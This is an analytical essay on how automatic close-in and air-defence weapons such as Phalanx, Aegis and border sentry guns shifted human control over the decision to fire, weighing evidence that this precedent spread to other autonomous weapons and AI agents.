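# How fixed defensive weapons made automatic engagement acceptable, and what followed for later rules on autonomy

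## Defensive weapons, human control and the claim to be tested

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that US Navy ships have carried since 1980 as their last defence against incoming missiles. It is a close-in weapon system, a short-range gun or missile mount that protects a ship or base when other defences have failed. In automatic mode, it fires on anything that meets its programmed criteria. If a cruise missile comes in low over the sea, for example, the radar detects it, the computer classes it as a threat, and the mount turns and fires. Nobody has to approve the engagement, meaning the act of firing on a target. A sailor at a control panel in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew follows the battle, can break it off with a manual override, according to *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a US Navy training text.

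Operators have little time to use the override. At the end of January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx against a missile launched by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The missile had come within about a mile. Carl Schuster, a retired navy captain, told CNN that it was probably about four seconds from impact when the gun destroyed it (Lendon, *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*). Press accounts do not specify which mode the gun was in.

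Weapons like this have guarded ships, bases and borders for more than four decades, mostly with little controversy. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argued that they should have been more controversial, because long use of automated air defences has led armed forces to accept a much smaller human role in the decision to fire, without public debate. Whether this is right depends partly on how some loosely used terms are defined.

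### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States have not agreed on an international definition of an autonomous weapon system, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March, but the working definitions are similar. Such a system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This wording closely follows *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs these weapons. (A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, so the wording may change.) The directive's definition expressly includes weapons with a supervisor who can override them, so a Phalanx in automatic mode qualifies whether or not a sailor is supervising it.

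The gun also has a manual mode, in which the computer does the same work but then displays a "recommend fire" cue, and the operator fires. In American terms, this makes the weapon semi-autonomous, because it engages only targets an operator has selected. Under the directive, an operator can select a target by picking out a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not by setting the weapon to attack any aircraft of a certain model.

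One switch moves the same gun from one class to the other, so the class describes how a crew uses a weapon at least as much as what the weapon can do. This is becoming a practical problem. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, pointed out that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous.

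Automation is a wider and older idea. Roboticists commonly call a machine automated if it runs through a fixed sequence of actions, and autonomous if its sensor readings determine what it does next. By that test a robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous, and an air defence system that cannot depart from its programmed sequence is automated. The distinction is of limited use for weapons, because the operator has the same role whether the program that finds, selects and fires on a target is fixed or flexible. Bode and Watts concede that both kinds cause similar trouble for the people supervising them. The important difference is which task the armed force has automated. A weapon can track targets, rank them and home in on them without a person and still fall outside the definition, as long as somebody selects the target.

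Governments and manufacturers also have a stake in which word is used, because "automated" suggests more human control than "autonomous" does. British doctrine of 2011 and 2017 reserved "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". Critics called that threshold unrealisable, and no shipboard gun comes close to meeting it.

### Five levels of control

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who has campaigned for limits on these weapons, proposed dropping the two-way split. In *Staying in the loop* (2016), he graded weapons by how much supervisory control a person has, and in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), he judged each level. Bode and Watts gave the levels the letters used below.

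| Level | What program and person do | If the person does nothing | Person's position | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | A person deliberates about a target, then starts the attack | No attack | In the loop | The ideal |
| b | A program lists targets and a person chooses | No attack | In the loop | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| c | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | No attack | In the loop | Unacceptable |
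| d | A program selects a target and a person has a short time to veto | Attack | On the loop | Unacceptable |
| e | A program selects and attacks | Attack | Out of the loop | Unacceptable |

Sharkey rejects level c because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Level d, the time-restricted veto, has the same weakness and also puts the operator under time pressure. It also makes attack the default, which in Sharkey's view undermines the presumptions in the law of armed conflict that protect civilians. This last objection is stronger for an unidentified aircraft, which may well qualify for a presumption of civilian status, than for a missile a mile from the ship, which does not.

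Writers disagree about whether level c puts a person in the loop or on it. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to ethics in military AI, follows ordinary usage, in which a person who must authorise the engagement is in the loop and a person who monitors and can step in is on it. Bode and Watts put level c on the loop because an operator who approves a machine's proposal is only reacting to it. That is a fair comment on the quality of the decision, but their label makes it less clear who has to act. The table keeps to ordinary usage, so a weapon with a person in the loop holds fire until somebody acts, while one with a person on the loop fires unless somebody intervenes.

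Bode and Watts have a good reason for grouping c and d together. They argue that when an air defence system runs at machine speed, a required approval becomes a veto in practice. The figures from the Gravely engagement help show how this happens. A missile flying at 600 miles an hour covers its last mile in six seconds. Schuster estimated that the gun needed a burst of two to three seconds. He also estimated that large pieces of wreckage can pierce the unarmoured parts of a ship from about 200 metres, a distance the missile crosses in under a second. An operator in manual mode who first saw the cue at one mile would have two or three seconds to read it, question it and press the button. A cue at longer range would leave more time, though the navy's training text puts the whole span from first detection to engagement at under a minute.

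Nobody can look for a second source of information in three seconds. In that time, the operator can check only whether anything on the screen looks plainly wrong, not whether the target is a proper one. A supervisor with a veto makes the same check.

Even when an engagement leaves the operator little time to judge, levels c and d still differ in what happens if the operator does nothing. At level c the gun does not fire and the ship's crew is left undefended, while at level d it fires, endangering whatever the computer has selected.

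Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adapted Sharkey's scale and left the time limit out of the fourth level, in which a human supervisor can override the program and abort the attack. A supervisor with ten minutes to stop a slow machine may exercise more judgement than someone approving shots against missiles. A weapon's level is therefore a poor measure of control unless one also knows how long the person has to act.

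### The limits in the words "static" and "defensive"

Static defence is the protection of a fixed place, such as a base or a border post. A ship moves, but its close-in gun covers only the ship and the space around it, so much the same idea holds at sea. "Defensive" adds that the weapon answers an attack. Between them the two words imply four limits:

- a known place, so that the commander can tell what else is likely to be there;
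- a narrow class of targets, in the original case fast incoming missiles and aircraft;
- a short activation, so that little can change between the decision to switch the weapon on and the shot;
- an attacker who moves first.

American policy contains most of this. The directive exempts certain weapons from review by senior officials, in a clause called the defensive exemption here. The clause mainly covers supervised weapons that engage materiel targets (equipment rather than people) to stop urgent or massed attacks on bases and crewed platforms. It specifies place, target and attacker, but does not limit how long the weapon may stay switched on. A general rule elsewhere in the directive does require every engagement to keep to a timeframe and area that match the commander's intentions.

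A weapon can lose one of these limits and keep the others. The 2023 text loosens the limit on place by covering networked defence, in which the weapon is not at the base it protects, but the target must still be equipment and the weapon must still be responding to an attack. The Phalanx stayed on the same ship for the same purpose, but its types of target widened. A later version, Block 1B, gained a surface mode for small boats and for slow or hovering aircraft such as helicopters, which have people aboard. The exporter of the Russian AK-630M-2 goes further, advertising it for use against troops and firing positions on the shore.

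The limit on duration can be loosened without changing the hardware. If a base leaves its gun in automatic mode overnight, the gun's location and programmed targets stay the same, but the officer who switched it on cannot know what will cross the airspace by morning. The requirement that the other side attack first is the weakest of the four limits, because no sensor measures it. The computer uses programmed criteria, based on data such as speed and course, as a substitute for hostile intent. A gun set to fire on any aircraft that crosses a given line would no longer require an attack, even if its location, target class and short activation period stayed the same.

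Loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target and then dive on it, can lack several of these limits at once. The Harpy, an early model, targets radars, which are a narrow class of equipment but may not be attacking anyone. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, reported that a selection of anti-personnel models could fly for between 15 minutes and six hours, with ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. Those weapons keep almost none of the original four limits. A good safety record for guns that shoot at missiles is evidence about weapons that keep the same limits, but only weak evidence about weapons that don't.

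### Norms and meaningful human control

A norm is a shared understanding, written or not, of what conduct is appropriate. Bode distinguishes between legal norms, which range from treaties to voluntary declarations, and social norms, which are often implicit and which states rarely discuss in public. A norm need not be universal; it can be limited to a particular group that considers the conduct appropriate in a particular setting. Repeated conduct alone does not establish a norm, because every navy might use an automatic mode only because it sees no alternative, and regret doing so.

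Meaningful human control is a proposed written norm. The campaign group Article 36 put the phrase forward in 2013 for the standard that people must control the use of force in substance and not only in form, and it asked for such control over each individual attack. Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control* (2016), described a minimum standard under which a person who presses a fire button when a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not have control in any substantive sense. Sharkey asks for much more. The commander or operator should be fully aware of the target area, be able to notice and react to changes, take an active part in the attack, have time to deliberate, and have a means of stopping the attack quickly. The sailor at the Phalanx panel clearly has a means of stopping the attack quickly but has no time to deliberate.

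Yet campaigners for a treaty have generally not objected to that sailor's gun. Bode and Watts explain why by dividing meaningful human control into three elements. The technological element covers the weapon's design, such as limits on target type. The conditional element covers where, when and for how long a force may use the weapon, and the decision-making element covers what the operator understands and can do. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition seeking a treaty, gave three reasons for setting systems such as the Phalanx apart: they work within tight parameters in fairly controlled surroundings, they target munitions rather than people, and humans can override them. The first two reasons are limits on where the weapon is used and what it targets. Only the third concerns the operator, and a four-second margin weakens it most.

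Bode and Watts reply that the other two elements should never outweigh the decision-making one. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini instead propose requiring a high level of human control by default, with exceptions only where states agree on them by treaty for specific weapons. An automatic gun aimed at missiles could then be a legitimate exception without lowering the standard for anything else. Most of the dispute is about whether the defensive gun is an exception with its own reasons or a precedent for other weapons. Roff and Moyes had listed this as an open question for negotiators, asking how far existing practice should shape what people expect in future.

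### The claim in three steps

The full claim that defensive weapons set a precedent has three steps: delegation, acceptance and spread. Each needs its own evidence, because proving one does little to prove the next.

The first step in the claim is that defence against fast attacks led armed forces to hand the decision to fire to machines. Requirements and manuals that cite reaction time would support this, especially if automatic modes appeared soon after the threats that outran human operators. In *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an official US Navy article, Kunstmann (2025) writes that close-in weapons were created to respond automatically, faster than humans can react. This gives the step some support, but an article written decades later is weaker evidence than a document from the design stage. Two findings would count against the step: automatic modes in weapons that face only slow threats,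 since speed could not then be the reason, and evidence that the real motive was to save on crew.

The next step in the argument is that repeated use made the delegation seem appropriate. Counting weapons cannot establish this. Bode cites an estimate that 89 states operate air defence systems, but some may not use the automatic mode, and those that do may not approve of it. Better evidence would be officials who treat supervised automatic fire as needing no justification, rules that permit it with little scrutiny, or fatal errors that lead to adjustments but never to withdrawal. Bode and Watts report that such errors led to some changes in tactics but no wider rethink. This step would be weaker if approval came before extensive use, or if forces kept the automatic mode for emergencies because they distrusted it. If people approve of these guns explicitly because of the four limits, their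 approval is conditional and covers only one kind of weapon, so their general standard for human control might not have changed at all.

Spread is the most ambitious step and the hardest to prove. It is the claim that this acceptance carried over to weapons without the original limits, and then to AI agents, software that carries out multi-step tasks for a person. Bode finds a reduced human role in air defence, in loitering munitions and in the software that suggests targets to commanders, and interprets the three as one developing norm. Their resemblance fits that interpretation, but separate causes could also produce it. Developers were already building loitering munitions in the 1980s, within about a decade of the Phalanx entering service, so those weapons may owe little to it. Showing spread would require evidence of a connection, such as negotiators or designers citing defensive guns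 as precedent, or officials widening an exemption clause by clause. For AI agents, the evidence would have to connect military practice to software companies and their customers. If users stop approving each action simply because approving is tedious, they have reached the same arrangement as the sailor for an unrelated reason.

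## Ship guns and missile interceptors

In 1967, Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-supplied missiles that flew low over the sea. The loss added to a wider worry that air defences reacted too slowly. According to Bode and Watts, three close-in systems entered service about a decade later: the French Crotale in 1978, the Soviet AK-630M in 1979 and the American Phalanx in 1980. They also report that modernised versions of all three are still in service and can run in manual or automatic mode.

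The order of events fits the first step of the claim, that fast attacks led armed forces to automate the decision to fire. Soviet missiles had sunk the Eilat, yet the Soviet navy fielded its own automatic gun a year before the Americans did. Because two rival navies adopted such guns, a shared threat is a likelier cause than one navy's preference for automation, though each was also watching the other.

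Written evidence of motive is weaker. Bode and Watts quote a judgement that by the 1970s "reaction time, firepower, and operational availability" had fallen behind the threat. The sentence comes from a 1998 web page about Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, so it is a later summary, not a designer's requirement. Reaction time is also only one of the three shortcomings it lists.

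Automated air defence predates the sinking of the Eilat. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), dates the first automatic system to the Second World War. Bell Laboratories and a laboratory at MIT invented it. A radar followed the target and a computer directed the fire, and this operating principle has hardly changed since. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) traces American interest in automating air defence to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and then to the fear of atomic attack. From the late 1950s, the SAGE network combined the signals of many radars, generated tracks of possible targets and showed operators which defences were in range. The operators still ordered the engagement, a step that the close-in systems of the 1970s automated as well.

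### An engagement from detection to assessment

An engagement by a close-in gun has six steps. The table shows what the machine does at each step and what the operator still does.

| Step | Machine | Person in manual mode | Person in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Radar picks up an object | Watches the display | Watches the display |
| Tracking | Computer works out course and speed | Compares the track with other information, if there is time | Same |
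| Classification | Computer tests the track against its criteria | Accepts or rejects the result under the rules of engagement | Can object, but need not agree |
| Ranking | Computer puts the most urgent threat first | Accepts the order or changes it | Can break off |
| Firing | Mount aims and, in automatic mode, fires | Gives the order to fire | Lets it fire or stops it |
| Assessment | Radar keeps following the target | Decides whether to fire again | Lets the gun continue or stops it |

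Most of the risk lies in classification, which relies on simple tests. According to SIPRI, the Phalanx computer checks whether the object is getting closer, whether its predicted path ends at the ship, and whether its speed lies between a lower and an upper limit. The crew can adjust these limits by hand. None of the tests identifies the object, so a piloted aircraft flying at the ship within the speed limits would pass all three.

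Larger systems often add an "identification, friend or foe" device, which sends a radio query that friendly aircraft answer. It can confirm that an aircraft is friendly but not that it is an enemy, because an aircraft may fail to answer for many reasons. SIPRI found such devices uncommon on close-in weapons. Forces protect airliners mainly by loading the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft into the system, which then calculates where it is safe to fire. If an airliner strays from its filed route, or nobody has entered that route, this protection has already failed by the time an operator looks at a screen.

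A close-in gun generally fires at the most imminent threat first. Ranking threats can also mean not firing at some of them. Iron Dome, Israel's anti-rocket system, predicts where each rocket will land and assesses whether the threat justifies firing an interceptor missile. It can let a rocket fall in an empty field.

In automatic mode, people do most of their work before the radar detects anything. They set the speed limits, load the flight paths and decide when to switch the mode on. Once a target appears, they can only veto the engagement.

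### How much time a person has

A ship's radar cannot detect a missile that is still below the horizon. The atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downwards, so radar reaches a little further than the eye. Its range in kilometres is about

4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ is the height of the antenna and h₂ the height of the missile, both in metres. An antenna 15 metres up and a missile at 5 metres give 4.12 × (3.87 + 2.24), or about 25 km. At 300 metres per second the missile crosses that distance in 84 seconds. This is close to the 1,100 km/h that Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, gives for Houthi cruise missiles. A supersonic missile at 850 metres per second needs 30 seconds.

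The machine uses up part of that time. Rapier, a British air defence missile, takes six seconds from detection to launch, according to SIPRI. The interceptor then has to fly out while the incoming missile keeps coming. Suppose the two are to meet at a distance R from the ship. If the missile flies at speed v and the interceptor averages speed u, the interceptor needs R/u seconds to get there, and the missile covers v × R/u in the meantime. The ship must therefore launch when the missile is still R(1 + v/u) away. With detection at distance D and a system response time of t, a person has

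(D − R(1 + v/u)) / v − t

seconds in which to decide. The next table uses a response time of six seconds and an assumed interceptor speed of 700 metres per second. It compares an early interception at 13 km with a late one at 3 km. The early figure is roughly the eight miles at or beyond which American destroyers had been stopping Houthi missiles before January 2024, according to the CNN report quoted in TWZ's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*.

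| Missile speed | Horizon to ship | Time to decide, interception at 13 km | Time to decide, interception at 3 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 84 s | 16 s | 64 s |
| 850 m/s | 30 s | none | 16 s |

An operator can have about a minute to respond to a single subsonic missile detected as soon as it clears the horizon. That is enough time to look at a second sensor or ask a colleague. But if the operator uses the whole minute and the interceptor misses at 3 km, there is little chance of a second shot. A ship relying on its own radar cannot intercept the supersonic missile at 13 km, because it would have to launch the interceptor when the missile was 29 km away and still below the horizon.

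These are good conditions. If waves or jamming hide the missile until it is 10 km away, the operator has about 13 seconds for a late shot at the slower missile and none for the faster one.

There is even less time when missiles arrive together. If four come over the horizon at once and one person checks them in turn, 64 seconds becomes 16 for each missile, and 16 becomes four. Bode and Watts, drawing on US Army research from 2005, cite the number of targets, along with speed, as a main reason for automating air defence. A computer handles many targets far better than a person does, and the Russian S-400 can reportedly engage 36 at once. A gun mount, however, still has to engage targets one at a time. With bursts of two or three seconds, a single mount could stop at most two subsonic missiles in their last mile, and only if it lost no time turning from one to the other.

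The arithmetic supports delegation for supersonic, late-detected or massed attacks, but much less so for a lone subsonic missile that the radar has tracked from the horizon. The result also depends on where the radar is. An aircraft at 3,000 metres could detect the same low-flying missile about 235 km away. If it passed the track to the ship, the crew would have some 13 minutes' warning of a subsonic missile. Navies can therefore gain time with better sensors as well as by removing the approval step, although a ship that always has its gun aboard will not always have an aircraft overhead.

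Ballistic missiles fly high, so the horizon matters less, but they are much faster. Hawley (2017), who had worked for decades on how people and machines share tasks in combat systems, judged in *Patriot Wars* that engaging ballistic missiles is "too complex and time-limited for direct, in-the-loop human participation".

### Aegis and authority given in advance

Aegis links a ship's radar, computers and weapons. The U.S. Navy put the first development model of the Aegis radar on a test ship in 1973. The navy's fact file, *AEGIS Weapon System*, describes Aegis as an automated system designed as a whole "from detection to kill" and able to follow more than 100 targets. No operator could assess 100 targets one at a time, so the crew needs a way to set in advance how the computer will respond to each kind of target.

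Crews do this through "doctrine", a set of rules entered into the combat system. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US Navy specification for combat-system manuals, describes how people insert doctrine by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions" to threats and surroundings. Crews can also choose how far to automate the matching of weapons to threats, since the manuals must cover manual, semiautomatic and automatic methods, as well as a fallback for damaged equipment.

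Suppose a captain orders the ship's computer to fire on any track that is inbound from the north, below 100 metres and faster than 250 metres per second. Before giving the order, the captain can spend an hour checking the rule against airline routes and the rules of engagement. When a missile later matches the rule, the computer carries out that order without anyone making a new decision about the missile.

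Armed forces have long given authority in advance, for instance in standing orders to a sentry. But a sentry can hold fire on seeing that the order was not meant for the situation, while a program applies the rule as written. The quality of the decision therefore depends on how well the captain predicts what will cross the airspace covered by the rule while it is in force, and that prediction becomes less reliable with every hour. Even with advance authority, the weapon still meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon, because the captain has approved a class of tracks and not a particular target.

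SIPRI reported in 2017 that Aegis crews kept the full automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. Aegis can also engage aircraft, ships and submarines, so the navy was limiting automatic fire to the small part of the system's work where time is shortest. The navy seems to have accepted automatic engagement only under strict conditions, which is evidence against the idea that routine use had made navies indifferent to who makes the decision.

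### Five systems compared

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), names Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot among weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions without a person firing each shot. The three systems differ in their operating modes and their criteria for engaging targets.

| System | Main task | Mode | Who sets the firing criteria |
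|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Last defence of a ship or base | Manual or automatic; SIPRI assumes that supervised automatic fire is standard | Designers fix the tests; the crew can adjust the speed limits |
| Aegis | Defence of a ship and its group, and attack | Several; full automatic for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles | The crew, through doctrine entered beforehand |
| Patriot | Defence of an area against aircraft and missiles | Varies with the threat and the circumstances | Designers and the operating force, through programmed parameters |
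| Iron Dome | Defence of towns and borders against rockets | Varies with the threat and the circumstances | Programmed parameters, chiefly the predicted point of impact |
| Arrow | Defence against ballistic missiles | Automatic in certain circumstances | Little public information |

Published descriptions of the same system can conflict. Bode and Watts collected several for Patriot. One source calls it nearly autonomous, with a person needed only for the final launch decision, while another classes it as an autonomous weapon under human supervision. Both can be right, because each describes a different mode. People involved in designing India's ballistic missile defence have gone further, saying that a person might be needed only to abort an interception.

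Two British statements about the Phalanx are hard to reconcile. In 2014 Lord Astor of Hever told Parliament that a person had to authorise weapons release even for defensive systems like this one. In 2023 Watts told a parliamentary committee, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, that the version on British ships can detect, track and engage missiles without immediate human supervision once it is in automatic mode. Lord Astor's answer did not define "authorise". If the word covers switching on the automatic mode, the statements agree, and a person is on the loop. If it means approving each burst, a person is in the loop, and either British crews do not use the automatic mode or the answer was wrong.

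### The catalogue of 28 systems and the count of 89 states

The catalogue that Bode and Watts published in 2021 is the broadest qualitative evidence on how far delegation has gone. It covers 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have operated: 11 close-in weapons, 11 that defend a wider area and six against ballistic missiles. For each system, they recorded the history, range, target types, upgrades and automated functions. Where they could, they added two rough measures of automation: how many targets the system can follow or engage at once, and its response time from detection to engagement in automatic mode.

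Bode and Watts give a response time of about six seconds for many of the close-in weapons, including Crotale, the Dutch Goalkeeper, Rapier, and the Russian Kashtan-M and Pantsir-S1. The S-400, which covers a much larger area, takes an estimated nine to ten seconds. They ask whether anyone can deliberate, and if necessary abort, in six seconds.

The question is a fair one for automatic mode, but the six-second response time is how fast the system can fire, not how soon it must. In manual mode, the operator has as much time as the missile's distance and speed allow, which in the calculation above ran from nothing to about a minute. In automatic mode, if the target is already in range and meets the criteria, the system fires after six seconds, even when the ship could safely have waited another thirty. Automatic mode can therefore cause part of the time pressure on its supervisor. A built-in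 delay, used whenever the distance permits, would give the supervisor more time.

The catalogue acknowledges most of its limits and describes its entries as indicative, not definite. It draws on manufacturers' marketing, ministry factsheets, think-tank reports, news and existing databases. Companies may overstate what their products can do, and both companies and ministries are reluctant to publish failed tests. "Autonomous" in a brochure sometimes means only that a launcher can work when cut off from the wider network. The catalogue omits Russia's A-135 because almost no public information was found on automation in its targeting and firing.

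Rules of engagement are a bigger gap, because they are often secret and change with the conflict. A launcher may have an automatic mode that its crews never use. Watts told the parliamentary committee that open sources give a general picture of what these systems could do but usually do not allow anyone to verify the operator's part in authorising a strike. The catalogue is therefore good evidence that armed forces bought the capability, but it reveals little about how often they used it.

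Bode and Watts deliberately included both weapons that campaigners consider unproblematic, such as Phalanx and Iron Dome, and weapons involved in the destruction of airliners. That selection makes sense for close study, but the 28 systems are not a random sample and cannot be used to derive a failure rate.

They also found that not all upgrades reduce the operator's role. New algorithms helped the Goalkeeper detect targets and switch between them faster, which leaves the operator less to do. A recent Crotale upgrade, by contrast, added an infrared camera. According to its maker, Thales, the operator can now see whether a dot on the radar is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. This helps the operator judge the target if the engagement lasts long enough to check the image.

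The estimate of at least 89 user states comes from SIPRI's 2017 survey, which found that 63 of them had deployed more than one type of system. Bode and Watts still used the estimate in 2021, and no newer count seems to have replaced it, so it is best treated as a historical figure. Sales figures from about the same time also suggest widespread use. Manufacturers had produced over 850 Phalanx mounts for more than 20 states by 2017, and one estimate put the world total of shipborne close-in weapons at 2,000. None of these figures separates guns that crews keep in automatic mode from guns they fire by hand.

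### Combat use since 2024

The many combat reports since 2024 do little to fill that gap. The best-known case is the USS Gravely's engagement in the Red Sea. CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East, announced that the destroyer had shot down an anti-ship cruise missile but did not name the weapon it used. Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) reports that a defence official later confirmed the use of the Phalanx but would not explain why the ship had needed it when destroyers carry several longer-range weapons.

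It was the first time in that conflict that an American ship had resorted to its close-in gun. Until then, destroyers had intercepted missiles miles away and had mostly faced one or two targets at a time, according to the same Navy Times article. Most of the early Red Sea engagements therefore left people some time to respond. Jan van Tol, an analyst quoted in the article, thought it was not yet clear how crews and systems would handle coordinated salvos. Eckstein (2024), in *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks*, reported that by March 2024 the navy and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had developed and fielded software updates for the destroyers in the Red Sea. Engineers ashore, as well as crews, therefore influence how the system reacts.

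An engagement off Israel in June 2025 shows how a crew and its combat system can divide the work. Several unidentified drones were circling the destroyer USS Thomas Hudner at 7,500 feet when one dropped several thousand feet and accelerated towards the ship. The crew manoeuvred evasively to test whether it was hostile, concluded that it was, and hit it with a missile less than a mile away. A second drone behind it was already too close for the ship's missiles. According to Naval News' *Suicide Drones Closed Within a Mile of U.S. Destroyer Defending Israel*, the combat management system selected the five-inch deck gun, which hit the drone with its third shot a few hundred feet from the ship.

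In this account, people had time to manoeuvre before deciding that the first drone was an enemy. The computer's part was to pick a weapon for the second drone. But the account comes from one anonymous official, and it is unclear whether a sailor approved the gun's fire. A system that selects the weapon while a person gives the order to fire is quite different from a Phalanx in automatic mode.

Fighting with Iran in 2026 brought the heavier attacks that van Tol had wondered about. On 7 May, missiles, drones and small boats attacked three American destroyers in the Strait of Hormuz. Officials told CBS that the ships and their aircraft fought for several hours and that the ships fired their five-inch guns and close-in weapons (CBS News' *U.S. strikes 2 Iranian ports as American warships come under fire*). CENTCOM (2026) said none of the ships was hit. The officials did not specify which weapons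 the ships fired at which targets, so it is unclear whether they fired the close-in guns at the crewed boats, and whether anyone left those guns in automatic mode while the boats were near.

The destroyer USS Spruance destroyed 12 drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles before returning home in November (Bahtic, 2026, *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East*). The USS Frank E. Petersen Jr. warded off scores of missiles and drones in ten months (Hlad, 2026, *After 40 days of combat, Navy destroyer returns home*). In September, CENTCOM stated that every attempted Iranian attack on American warships had failed.

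This is good evidence that layered defences work, even against repeated attacks, but poor evidence about delegating the decision to fire. All of it comes from one navy, which announces its interceptions but not the modes its crews used. Its announcements therefore don't show whether a gun fired on its own or a sailor pressed a button.

### The case for automatic fire

The case for these weapons begins with the danger of firing too late. Against a supersonic missile detected late, or several missiles at once, a destroyer crew that insists on approving each shot may lose a ship carrying some 300 people. Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then director of the US Missile Defense Agency, said in 2019 that given today's speeds, "there's no other answer other than to leverage artificial intelligence". For the attacks Hill had in mind, the time calculation supports his claim.

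A mistaken shot at sea is less likely to hurt anyone than one over a city, and an incoming missile has nobody aboard. Defenders of the guns can also argue that people are still involved in the decision. An officer chooses when to switch on the automatic mode, the crew knows where the ship is and what traffic to expect, and somebody has set the criteria for firing and can stop the gun. On this view, people make their judgement earlier, when they have time to make it well, and requiring them to approve a shot within three seconds would add only the appearance of control.

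Bode and Watts answer that the demand for faster reactions is like a self-fulfilling prophecy, because each gain in machine speed makes the human operator look slower and creates a reason to automate more. This reply is weak when a close-in gun faces an incoming missile, because the attacker chose the missile's speed and the defender cannot slow it down. It is stronger when a crew leaves the automatic mode on in quiet waters, or when a navy stops looking for ways to get earlier warning because the gun seems to have solved the problem.

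More seriously, the defence holds only if the object on the radar is a missile. Patriot and Aegis crews have both destroyed aircraft that were no threat. Early human judgement helps only if the criteria distinguish missiles from other objects. Three tests of course and speed will do that more reliably on open water than under an air route.

Even critics of autonomous weapons accept much of this case. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, observes that Goalkeeper and Phalanx have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than newer weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* adds that the operator was often beside the weapon, which is another reason campaigners set such guns apart. Designers also seem to have considered the surroundings when they adapted the Phalanx for use on land. The shipboard gun can also fire at fast attack boats,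 but the land version, Centurion, engages only incoming projectiles. SIPRI attributes the difference mainly to the greater risk on land of hitting the wrong target.

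## Armed sentries on borders

A ship's close-in gun fires mostly at targets with nobody aboard. In the 2000s, South Korean and Israeli companies built similar weapons for use against people. They put a machine gun on a fixed mount, with cameras instead of radar and software that finds and follows anyone who approaches. SIPRI found only three models of these sentry guns in 2017: Samsung Techwin's SGR-A1, Rafael's Sentry Tech and DoDAAM's Super aEgis II. All three guard a fixed place against intruders, so they keep most of the limits placed on the Phalanx, but they are not restricted to targeting equipment. If armed forces had accepted automatic fire in general, manufacturers should have been able to sell it for borders as openly as for ships.

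### How the SGR-A1 deals with an intruder

Samsung Techwin developed the SGR-A1 robotic sentry to guard the demilitarised zone (DMZ), the fortified strip about 250 km long between North and South Korea. According to Velez-Green (2015), in *The Foreign Policy Essay*, it has three low-light cameras, heat and motion detectors, and software that can spot a person about two miles away by day and one mile at night. Kumagai (2007), in *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone*, reported that the software can also tell people from animals.

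According to Military Periscope's weapons database entry *SGR-1 sentry robot*, the program treats anyone who enters the zone as an enemy, then challenges the person and tries to identify them through voice recognition and an access code. Anyone who does not give a valid code within a short time may face an alarm, rubber bullets or live fire from a light machine gun with a range of about 800 metres. The software can also recognise a surrender, such as when a person drops a weapon and raises both hands.

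A person who does not give the code is not necessarily an enemy, just as an aircraft that does not answer an "identification, friend or foe" query in air defence is not necessarily hostile. A refugee would not know the code, and a wounded South Korean soldier might be unable to say it. The cameras cannot settle whether the person is an enemy, because sentry guns detect people mainly by heat and movement and, as SIPRI points out, cannot distinguish a civilian from a soldier.

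The presumption of hostility therefore replaces a judgment that the sensors cannot make. Velez-Green defends it by arguing that the DMZ is so heavily fortified that no civilians are in it, and that most North Korean refugees travel through China, Laos and Thailand instead. But some still try to cross the DMZ, and StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2008) lists refugees among the people whom sensors failed to detect in an early South Korean trial. Velez-Green accepts that the presumption would be wrong on a border such as the US-Mexico border, where the vast majority of people crossing pose no military threat.

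### The dispute over automatic fire

Published accounts disagree about whether a person or the robot chooses between the alarm, the rubber bullets and the machine gun. In 2007 Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team, said that a human should make "the ultimate decision about shooting". Velez-Green infers from "should" that the robot could make that decision itself. The inference is weak because an engineer can state a principle that the hardware also enforces. Also in 2007, Samsung told *Popular Science* that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button.

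The best-known source for the claim that the Samsung gun could fire autonomously is a 2008 report that researchers at Cal Poly, a Californian university, wrote for the US Office of Naval Research. It described the system as capable of "autonomous firing of its weapon", as quoted in The Oracle, a student newspaper. The report was a study of ethics and risk in military robotics, so its description of the gun is weaker evidence than a technical inspection would be. Velez-Green also cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin, the *International Review of the Red Cross* and several news organisations as describing an autonomous function. Later writers may have relied on the same early descriptions, so these accounts are not necessarily independent.

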